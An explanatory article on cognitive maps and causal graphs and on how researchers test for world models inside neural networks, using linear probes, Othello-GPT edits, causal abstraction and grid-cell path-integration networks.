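# Cognitive maps and causal graphs in learned neural network models

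## What cognitive maps and causal graphs are

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or items relate to one another. An animal, a person or a machine can use it to find routes it has never taken or infer relationships it has never observed. The idea comes from psychology, where it was first used to explain how rats find their way through mazes. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Causal graphs come from statistics, philosophy and computer science, where people use them to work out how changing one variable would affect others.

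Researchers now look for cognitive maps and causal graphs inside artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights. Both are kinds of world model, a term for any internal structure in a network that mirrors the system its data come from. Nobody instructs a network to build either one. A network that learns to predict text or walk through a simulated house is scored only on its predictions or steps, and it may succeed by using word statistics or shortcuts that don't resemble a map.

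### Rats, mazes and the hippocampus

In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant account of learning was stimulus and response. If a rat found food after turning left at a corner, its habit of turning left there grew stronger. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought rats knew more than this. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022), a survey of the idea's history, describes two of his observations. Rats that explored a maze while fully fed, neither getting nor wanting a reward, still learned routes through it, which psychologists call latent learning. Rats could also take shortcuts, which a chain of habits tied to particular spots does not explain. Similarly, an animal with a map can find a detour when something blocks its usual path. In 1948 Tolman concluded that a rat acquires a "field map of the environment".

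Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the most famous shortcut experiment. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues taught rats to cross a platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to a food box. They then blocked the runway and opened 18 straight paths fanning out from the platform. One of these led close to where the food had been, and 19 of 53 rats chose it, while nine chose the next most popular path. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 47 experiments from 13 published studies of this task, including the original. Animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they favoured paths next to the one they had trained on. Some human participants did pick the shortcut, but closer testing showed that they were following a visual cue (Tolman's own maze had a lamp behind the food). These results don't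 prove that rats lack maps, but they do mean that behaviour which looks like map use can have a simpler explanation, and the same problem arises with neural networks. Historians also disagree about what Tolman meant. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that readers distort his 1948 paper when they treat it as a forerunner of later psychology.

O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarising their 1978 book, defined Tolman's notion more strictly because they found it too loose. They described a map as a set of place representations connected by rules that represent the distances and directions between them. The animal builds the map while exploring, using its own movements to work out distances and directions. It can then travel between places by any available route, including towards places it cannot perceive. They contrasted this with route strategies such as "go to the light"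 or "turn right 90° at the corner", which need no map.

They also proposed that the map is in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky had reported in 1971 that it contains place cells, neurons that fire mainly when the animal is at one spot. In 2005 a team that included May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The Nobel Assembly (2014) awarded O'Keefe and the Mosers its prize in physiology or medicine for these discoveries.

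The hippocampus may matter less than this history suggests. According to The Transmitter's news report *Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus* (November 2026), some mice born with no hippocampus and almost no neocortex can still learn a complicated maze and remember the route later. A separate team found that typical mice carry spatial information throughout the brain. It is unclear whether typical mice solve the maze with the same circuits as the mice without a hippocampus. Learning a maze also doesn't always require a map, since a memorised series of turns can be enough.

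Cognitive maps can also represent things other than places. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* describes a 2016 experiment in which Constantinescu and colleagues taught people to associate symbols with pictures of a bird whose neck and legs varied in length. These two lengths define a two-dimensional "bird space" in which each bird is a point. Brain scans during the task showed a sixfold symmetry like the one grid cells produce when an animal moves through a room.

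### Coordinates and transition graphs

A map can store places as coordinates or as a network of connections. *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* (Peer, Brunec and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "map" only for coordinates and calls the network a cognitive graph. In the broader usage both are maps, and the network is called a transition graph. Its nodes are states, and each link is labelled with the action that leads from one state to the next.

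Suppose a town's library is 300 metres east of its bakery, and its station is 400 metres north of the library. Someone who has walked only those two stretches, and who stores coordinates, has the bakery at (0, 0), the library at (300, 0) and the station at (300, 400). By subtracting coordinates, they can work out that the station is 500 metres from the bakery in a straight line, about 53 degrees north of east, even though they have never walked that shortcut. The coordinates don't show whether a canal runs across it.

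The transition graph of the same town has a link labelled "go east" from the bakery to the library and another labelled "go north" from the library to the station. Suppose the walker has also learned, on other days, that going north from the bakery leads to a park and going east from the park leads to the station. If the library road closes, the walker can delete that link, search the remaining ones and find a detour through the park, without having made that whole trip before. The graph alone doesn't give the bearing from the bakery to the station, but it records which moves are possible. It can also represent one-way streets, which straight-line distance can't because it is the same in both directions.

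A labelled graph is an intermediate form whose links carry rough local lengths and angles that need not fit together into one consistent plane. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, tested whether people's knowledge takes this form. Participants explored a virtual hedge maze on foot for ten minutes, learning where eight objects stood, and then had to walk from one object to another by the shortest route. They reached the target on 53% of ordinary trials and 60% of trials with a barrier in the way, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. On the successful barrier trials, 90% of the routes were ones they had never taken during exploration, so they were not replaying remembered routes. They also tended to choose the physically shorter of two routes with the same number of junctions, which a graph without lengths would not explain. People were much worse at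 shortcuts than at these detours. In an earlier experiment in the same maze, participants had to walk in a straight line to the target, and half were close to chance, with an average error of around 70 degrees across all participants.

Peer and colleagues review studies in which people walked through virtual mazes with hidden wormholes, which made the layout impossible to draw as a flat map but easy to represent as a graph. Participants still learned to get around, and many did not report noticing anything odd. Peer and colleagues nevertheless think that people have both maps and graphs and use whichever suits the environment and the task. They cite brain-imaging work in which one part of the hippocampus tracked straight-line distance while another tracked distance along the path.

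### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

The nodes of a causal graph are variables, or quantities that can take different values, such as air pressure, a barometer reading or the arrival of a storm. Low pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the graph has an arrow from pressure to each of them but none between the barometer reading and the storm. Because that arrow is missing, the barometer reading helps predict the storm only when the pressure is unknown.

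In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. In a Bayesian network, a common tool in statistics and machine learning, an arrow may mean only that one variable helps to predict another. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* gives the example of an arrow from the quality of a conference to the content of a talk there. The quality of the conference helps to predict what the talk will be like but hardly causes it.

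A structural causal model adds numbers to the graph. It has an equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and a noise term, where the noise stands for everything the graph leaves out. Let X be the amount of fertiliser a plant gets and Y its growth, both measured as differences from the average, and let the model be

Y = 2X + U

where U is the noise: soil, light, luck. X has no cause in the graph, so its own equation consists of noise alone. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model this means deleting the equation for X, putting the constant x in its place and leaving every other equation alone.

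A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case if a variable had been different. If a plant had X = 1 and grew by Y = 2.5, then the equation Y = 2X + U gives its noise term U as 0.5. To work out how much that plant would have grown with X = 3, we keep U at 0.5, because its soil and luck are the same, and get Y = 2 × 3 + 0.5 = 6.5. For a plant about which nothing else is known, do(X = 3) gives an expected growth of 6, if the noise averages zero.

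Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this framework, arranged causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels. The first level, association, concerns what observing one variable reveals about another. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when somebody acts. The third and highest level concerns counterfactuals. Answers at one level do not in general settle questions at the next, and the fertiliser model shows why.

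Let X and U each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of each other. Y then has variance 5. Now take a rival model in which the arrow runs the other way, because the gardener watches the plants and feeds the thriving ones more. Growth Y follows a bell curve with variance 5, and X = 0.4Y + W, where W is separate noise with variance 0.2. A little algebra shows that this model produces exactly the same joint distribution of X and Y. No quantity of observations, however large, will favour one over the other. They differ only about what happens when somebody acts:

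| Question | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Average Y among plants observed to have X = 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Average Y after do(X = 3) | 6 | 0 |
| Average X after do(Y = 5) | 0 | 2 |

Extra assumptions can make it possible to infer the causal direction from the data. If the equations are linear and the noise is independent and does not follow a bell curve, only one direction fits the data. Without these assumptions, models in either direction can again fit.

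Similarly, experimental results can't always answer counterfactual questions. Suppose doctors give a drug to patients chosen by coin toss, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half of patients who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm the half who would otherwise have recovered. Both explanations imply the same result for every experiment of this kind, but they have different implications for a patient who took the drug and recovered. Under the first, she would have recovered without it, while under the second, she would have stayed ill.

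### How maps and causal graphs are related

A transition graph contains some causal information. Its links are labeled with actions, and an action is a kind of intervention, so an agent with the graph can predict the result of a move before making it. Drawn as a causal graph, it has arrows from the current state and the chosen action to the next state. Coordinates alone lack this causal information because they only describe where things are.

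A learner can treat the links in its map as effects of its actions if it chose those actions at random. If it only watched someone else move, it may get the effects wrong, because that person may have had reasons for moving that the learner could not see. For example, someone who sees a local take the footbridge only on dry days may wrongly conclude that footbridges are always dry.

Even a perfect transition graph can omit information that a causal graph contains, because it treats each state as a single unit. For example, a room's state might consist of the setting of a heating dial, the temperature of a radiator and whether there is frost on the window. Turning up the dial leads from the state "low, cold, frosted" to the state "high, warm, clear". This link is compatible with several causal graphs. The dial may heat the radiator, which clears the window, or it may heat the radiator and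 separately run a heating wire in the glass. These causal graphs can give different predictions for an action that has no link in the transition graph, such as warming the radiator with a blowtorch while the dial stays low. If the arrows run from dial to radiator to window, one can predict that the frost will melt, whereas the transition graph gives no prediction until somebody has tried the action.

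### World models inside a network

When a neural network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These change with each input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running vector at a token is called the residual stream. If a language model has a map of Europe, its activations at the word "Vienna" are a natural place to look for it.

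A language model gains most of its knowledge from training on next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The penalty formula contains no term for maps or causes, so they can arise only if they help the model predict the next token.

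What would count as having one? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, proposed a definition, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera turns it into input, the network turns the input into activations, and the activations determine the output to the motors. Now take a much simplified copy of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if some simple function computes this copy from them. In symbols, let α be the observation that turns a state w of the world into input, f₁ the part of the network that turns input into activations, and φ the function that simplifies the world. The requirement is a simple function g such that

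g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

at least to a good approximation. Often g has to be linear, in which case it is what researchers call a linear probe. The restriction to simple functions carries most of the weight. With an arbitrarily complicated g, one could extract a floor plan from almost any activations that had not lost the information, and g would have done the work instead of the network. The simplified copy also has to be simple in its relation to the world, or at least something that a person can interpret.

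Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can extract it directly from the input. This may exclude some maps found in language models' activations, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. They call a world model emergent if it cannot be extracted just as simply from the output. This condition excludes cases such as a network trained to label the mood of a text, which will naturally represent mood internally, so finding that representation reveals little.

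A network can satisfy all of this without using its model. One set of activations might encode the floor plan while the motors depend entirely on another set. Li and colleagues therefore also define a causal world model. The strict version requires the simplified copy to determine the whole output, which they consider unlikely for a system as complex as ChatGPT. The weaker version requires it to determine only some simplified aspect of the output. Their example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when the researchers held that neuron at one value and negative text when they held it at another, though the neuron alone could not determine the next character. The philosophical literature on animals includes a similar requirement. *Memory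 Structure and Cognitive Maps* holds that a representation with the right internal structure is not really a map if it is never used for navigation.

The definition concerns what is inside the network, not how well it predicts. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a giant lookup table, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. They also consider only representations of the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work. A network could therefore meet their definition with a set of coordinates, without having a transition graph or a causal graph.

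The word "causal" in "causal world model" refers to the network's own computation, which is a causal system because activations in early layers influence activations in later ones. Researchers can intervene on these activations. The graph of these influences differs from any causal graph of the world that the network might hold. The neuron for reviewers' moods, for example, has a causal effect on the text, but it is a single number and does not encode a causal graph. The two graphs can also disagree. A weather network may compute its storm forecast from barometer readings, so its internal graph has an arrow from the reading to the storm, even though moving a barometer's needle by hand does not cause a storm in the world.

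## How researchers test whether a network contains a map

Researchers who suspect that a network contains a map usually start by trying to read it out of the activations with a linear probe, which plays the part of the simple function g in the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. If that works, they can edit the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Causal abstraction, a more demanding test, compares the network's computation with an entire causal graph. (Other tests look only at the sequences a network produces and never open it up.)

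### Linear probes

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations contain the latitudes of cities. We run the model on a list of city names and record the activations at the last token of each name. This gives a vector hᵢ, often thousands of numbers long, for each city i, and we look up the city's true latitude yᵢ. The probe predicts latitude as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w·hᵢ + b. The usual training method, ridge regression, chooses the w and b that minimise

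Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The language model stays fixed. The first term is the sum of squared errors, and the second penalises large weights in proportion to λ. Without the penalty, the probe could fit any list of latitudes perfectly, even a random one, because there are often more activations per city than cities. If we first subtract the averages from the activations and latitudes, the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where H has one row of activations per city and I is the identity matrix.

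We then test the probe on cities that played no part in its training. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the predicted latitude and ȳ the average latitude of the test cities. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing ȳ scores 0.

For example, suppose a network has a single activation, which equals −1, 0 and 1 for three training cities at latitudes 40, 52 and 58. Their average latitude is 50. With λ = 1, the formula gives w = 18/(2 + 1) = 6, so the probe predicts 50 + 6h. Three test cities have activations −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and latitudes 45, 54 and 60. The probe predicts 47, 53 and 59 for them, so R² is 1 − 6/114, or about 0.95. Without the penalty, w would be 9, and the steeper line would fit the training cities better but lower R² on the test cities to 0.89.

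When the property is a category, such as whether a square on a game board is empty, the probe computes a score for each category and picks the one with the highest score. Researchers then report the probe's accuracy.

### Why a good probe can mislead

The probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the property on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Because the labels are random, the network should not encode them, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels has a selectivity of only 2 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear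 probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as small neural network probes, and more selective.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the real and control tasks are too different to compare. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, so a part-of-speech probe needs context, but in the control task "love" always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise it. High selectivity can also occur when a probe for latitude actually relies on climate, because it would still predict latitude much better than random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property being probed for.

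To check whether a probe relies on correlates of location, such as climate or language, researchers test it on whole groups left out of its training. For example, they might train it on every continent but one and test it on the remaining one, where the usual links between latitude, climate and language may not hold. They also run the same probe on simpler inputs, such as static word embeddings, and on an untrained copy of the network, because even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input.

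The best control depends on which shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation vector from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As one control, the researchers shuffled the true labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes still did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

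In *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard derived their control from a causal model of the training data. They trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each training text contains the starting grid, the final grid and the 6 to 10 actions between them, such as "move" and "turn left", but not the intermediate grids. They trained probes to read off, after each action, the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether there was a rock in front of it.

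A probe could succeed by reading the robot's actions from the activations and simulating their effects itself. To test for this, Jin and Rinard trained the same kind of probe for a made-up world with different rules, in which "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. A probe that did the whole simulation would be equally accurate in both worlds. If it is more accurate with the real rules, the language model must have done part of the simulation.

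Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the language model is trained on world A and the probe is trained and tested on world B. If M is the real world and M′ is the made-up one, the language model's contribution is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M). Measuring this directly would require training a second language model on M′. Jin and Rinard instead compute acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), which requires only a second probe. This cannot overstate the contribution, because the symmetry between the two sets of rules ensures that acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M).

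On steps 6 to 10, which the model had seen as the final grids of some programs, a two-layer nonlinear probe was about 51% accurate, and after the correction about 15 points of that came from the language model. On the other steps, the probe was about 58% accurate, but only about 7 points came from the language model. The result also depends on the choice of made-up world. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise, probably because the robot's path mostly became its own mirror image and the labels barely changed. For ordinary English, it is much harder to work out what the text would have been under different rules.

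### Othello-GPT

Even a probe that passes every control doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different value, predict how the network's output should change, and compare the prediction with the actual output. The best-known example is from *Emergent World Representations*, for which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on the board game Othello.

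In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so working out the state of the board from a list of moves takes some calculation. Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without the board or the rules. Its training data was 20 million games of random legal play, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc.

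On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network, so most of their accuracy did not depend on what the network had learned. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The trained network appeared to represent the board, but in a nonlinear form.

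The earlier linear probes were trained on the wrong property, the colour of each disc. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for always choosing the most common state of each square at that point in a game. Colour is hard to read linearly because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so the probe would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies and finds that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven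 language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2. They recovered board features without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were similar across models.

The edits provided the stronger evidence. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move, step by step, until the nonlinear probe read a different disc there. They repeated this at each later layer, because information from before the edit would otherwise return. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting both wrong and missing moves. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. That result is hard to explain by memory of similar games, since no training game reached such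 a board.

With the "mine" and "yours" labels, Nanda and colleagues could make these edits by addition. Adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer changed who owned a disc and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors.

These experiments don't show how the network works out the board. In 2024, researchers analysed Othello-GPT and found many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board. For example, one neuron fires when a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The network applies this rule only to that part of the board. The rule also gives the wrong result when one of those discs belongs to the current player, and later layers have to correct the mistake. Another 610 neurons each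 detect, almost without error, arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network is a collection of such rules, although they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them.

I don't think this undermines the board itself, since the edits work however the network computes it.

Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to update the board one move at a time over a whole game. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60. They also found signs that the network predicts legal moves in more than one way. From about the thirtieth move, it often computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the network's internal board in these late positions still changed the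 predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average. Othello-GPT therefore uses its internal board, but nobody has found a general rule inside the network for flipping discs.

### Predicting what a network will encode

It would be useful to know in advance which features a network will encode. One hypothesis is that it encodes exactly the features it needs to predict the next token. In May 2026 a researcher tested this on small transformers, publishing numerical predictions beforehand so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

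One transformer learned to predict paths through 8×8 mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal but not on where the path began, so the researcher predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 10 percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. The probe was right 20% of the time on the trained network and 5% on the untrained one, a gap of 15 points. The researcher then proposed a weaker hypothesis, that attention, which moves information between tokens, may carry early inputs forward whether or not they are useful, while features that take computation may appear only when the task requires them.

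The next test used records of requests to a NASA web server in 1995. As predicted, the network encoded the size of the first response in a session, with a gap of 0.17. It was also predicted not to encode a running count of large responses, which it would have to compute and did not seem to need. The gap for that count was 0.29, and still 0.22 after correcting for position in the session, so this prediction failed as well. The networks were tiny, and neither test directly checked that the network produced valid next steps. Still, the results are a reason not to infer that a network uses a feature just because a probe can find it.

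### Causal abstraction

Editing a board tests one representation at a time, while causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about how a network reaches its answer. Researchers write the hypothesis as a small causal graph. For adding two-digit numbers, the graph might have a variable for whether to carry a one. The ones digits determine the carry, and the carry and the tens digits determine the rest of the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory. Researchers align each variable in the graph with a part of the network, and the graph counts as an abstraction of the network if both behave the same way under matching interventions.

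The interventions are usually swaps between two inputs. For example, the sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. In the graph, giving the first sum the carry value of the second changes its answer from 91 to 81. Researchers then run the network on both sums, copy the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the output is 81, it matches the graph's answer. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two answers match.

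A variable is seldom encoded in its own separate neurons, so researchers first learn an alignment map φ, an invertible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They apply φ to the activations from the network's runs on two inputs, swap the chosen coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to get back to ordinary activations. The standard method, distributed alignment search, restricts φ to rotations and trains it to make the network's outputs after a swap match the causal graph's outputs after the corresponding swap.

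The test is worthless unless φ is restricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough φ can, roughly speaking, identify the input from the activations and supply whatever activations lead to the required output. In practice, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy with a flexible φ on a task about who receives a gift in a sentence, even though they could not do the task. With a linear φ, the match was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

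*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also produce false matches. It tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a language model uses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. The swaps still worked with a linear map. One direction in the activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The map tied the two together, so swapping the gender moved the activations along the verb direction, although the model itself makes no such connection.

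Even when a hypothesis is plausible, a flexible enough method can appear to find a variable that the network doesn't use. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations fail to find the carry in two-digit addition, but a slightly more flexible linear map appears to find it in two dimensions. Deleting those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. A real carry adds ten to the answer, but the same kind of map could also make the supposed carry change the answer by other amounts.

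### Edits along a curve

An edit can also fail because it moves the activations to values they would never normally take. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives a simple example in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. Its researchers trained a model on mountain car, a simulation in which a car must build momentum to get out of a valley. The model receives an image and an action, such as accelerating left, and predicts the next image.

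Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Part of the model turns each image into 64 activations. As the car moves, these trace a curve that folds back on itself, so two distant positions of the car can have similar activations. The researchers averaged the activations for each small range of positions and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then tried to move the car from −0.4 to 0.4, on a track that runs from −1.2 to 0.6, by editing the activations in 20 steps. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the edits followed the curve, but when they followed a straight line, it became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination.

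Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Wurgaft and colleagues report that distances between the model's "outputs" have a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the activation curve and 0.06 with straight-line distances. In this experiment they computed those outputs from the same activations, so some agreement was inevitable. The images in Goodfire's interactive demonstration are blends of the 20 nearest neighbours, so a blurred car shows that the edit has moved the activations outside their familiar range, not what the model would draw.

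A test on Llama 3.1 8B avoids this problem because it uses the model's own answers. When the model is asked questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?", its activations for the days form a loop. Edits along the loop shifted the answer through neighbouring days in order, while straight-line edits made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. The straight-line edits also took the answers nearly three times as far from the model's normal range. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting curves to naturally occurring activations could help rule out the arbitrary alignments that are a problem for causal abstraction. But they had to know the order of the days and the position of the car before they could fit the curves.

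## Networks trained to keep track of their own position

Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, as a sailor does from speed, heading and elapsed time. Neuroscientists think that grid cells help animals do this. Several groups have therefore trained artificial networks on the task to see whether grid cells would appear in them too, and for some years it seemed that they did.

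### Path integration as a training task

In the usual set-up, a simulated animal wanders around an empty arena about two metres wide. At each time step the network receives the animal's velocity vₜ and must report the new position,

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜΔt

where Δt is the length of a step. The network is recurrent, which means that its activations at one step feed into the next, so it can carry a record of earlier movements forward. Training reduces the error in the reported positions. Two running totals, one for east-west and one for north-south, would be enough to solve the task, so nothing about it obviously calls for hexagons.

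Researchers also have to choose the form of the network's output, which turned out to matter a great deal. They can train the network to output coordinates, or to make hundreds of output units, each assigned a spot in the arena, behave like place cells.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 units to report its position as coordinates. The training penalised high activity and large weights as well as errors. Some units became active at several spots arranged in a regular lattice. Others were active along a wall or in parallel bands, and neuroscientists have recorded cells of both these types in the entorhinal cortex. The wall units appeared earlier in training than the grid-like ones, the same order as in young rats. But the lattices had few repeats, and their shape depended on the arena's. They were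 roughly rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas real grid cells usually form hexagons even in a square box.

In the same year, Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported grid-like units in a network that learned to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each with a bell-shaped bump of activity around one location. The units were in a layer with heavy dropout, a technique that silences random units during training. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) argued in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* that the units' activity patterns were no more hexagonal than smoothed random noise. They got much cleaner hexagons by changing the shape of the simulated place cells' activity bumps, and gave a theory of why this worked.

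### Why hexagons can fall out of the target

In their version, each target unit has a narrow bump of activity minus a wider one, so its activity dips below zero in a ring around its spot. Let r(x) be the activity of one of the network's internal units at each place x. Training changes this firing map at a rate of roughly

−λr + Σr

where λ is the strength of the penalty on weights and Σ(x, x′) measures how similar the target activity is at places x and x′. If the target units cover the arena evenly, the similarity depends only on how far apart the two places are. Any firing map can then be treated as a sum of waves, or stripes of different spacings and directions, each growing or shrinking on its own. The waves that are strongest in the target grow fastest and take over.

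Suppose the narrow bump has width σ₁, the wide one has width σ₂, and both have the same total activity. The strength of waves with wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the spacing of the stripes, is then

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

For very broad stripes the two terms cancel, and for very fine stripes both vanish, so the strength peaks in between. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the peak is at stripes about 78 cm apart, and doubling both widths doubles the spacing. A plain bell-shaped target lacks the second term, so its strength peaks at k = 0, which means uniform activity.

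This determines the spacing of the stripes but not their direction, and a unit can combine several directions. The hexagons arise because activity also can't be negative. Three equal waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5. Two waves at right angles make a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2, so it loses more when the negative part is cut off.

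The theory is elegant, but velocity appears nowhere in it. It derives the grid from the target.

### The objection and the replies

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often path integration leads to grid cells. They varied the type of recurrent network, the activation function, the training procedure and the target. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8. The score measures how well the repeating pattern in a unit's firing map correlates with rotated copies of itself. It equals the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees minus the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150 degrees.

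Most of the networks learned to track their position. Few had even one grid-like unit, although the search focused on settings that had produced grids before.

Whether grid cells developed depended on the target. Networks that reported coordinates developed none, and neither did those with plain bell-shaped targets. Earlier papers had described subtracting two bumps of different widths but equal height. This didn't work either, because the wider bump has more total activity, so the broad waves don't cancel. The published code instead used a difference of softmaxes, which rescales each set of bumps to add to one across all the target units. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried many other combinations of bump heights, sampling densely where the theory predicts grids. Of 1,086 runs, one scored better than the softmax networks, but two more runs with the same settings and different random seeds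 scored poorly.

Even with the softmax target, modest changes to the width of the bumps could make the grids disappear. When grids did form, their spacing depended on the chosen width, so it can't count as a prediction about the brain. Almost every network had a single grid spacing, whereas an animal's grid cells come in several modules. Cells in a module share a spacing and orientation, and each module's spacing is about 1.4 times that of the next smaller one. The targets are unlike real place cells, which have no ring of negative activity, have firing fields of different sizes and often fire at more than one spot. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target units varied field sizes and several spots each, the networks estimated position just as accurately but had no grid cells.

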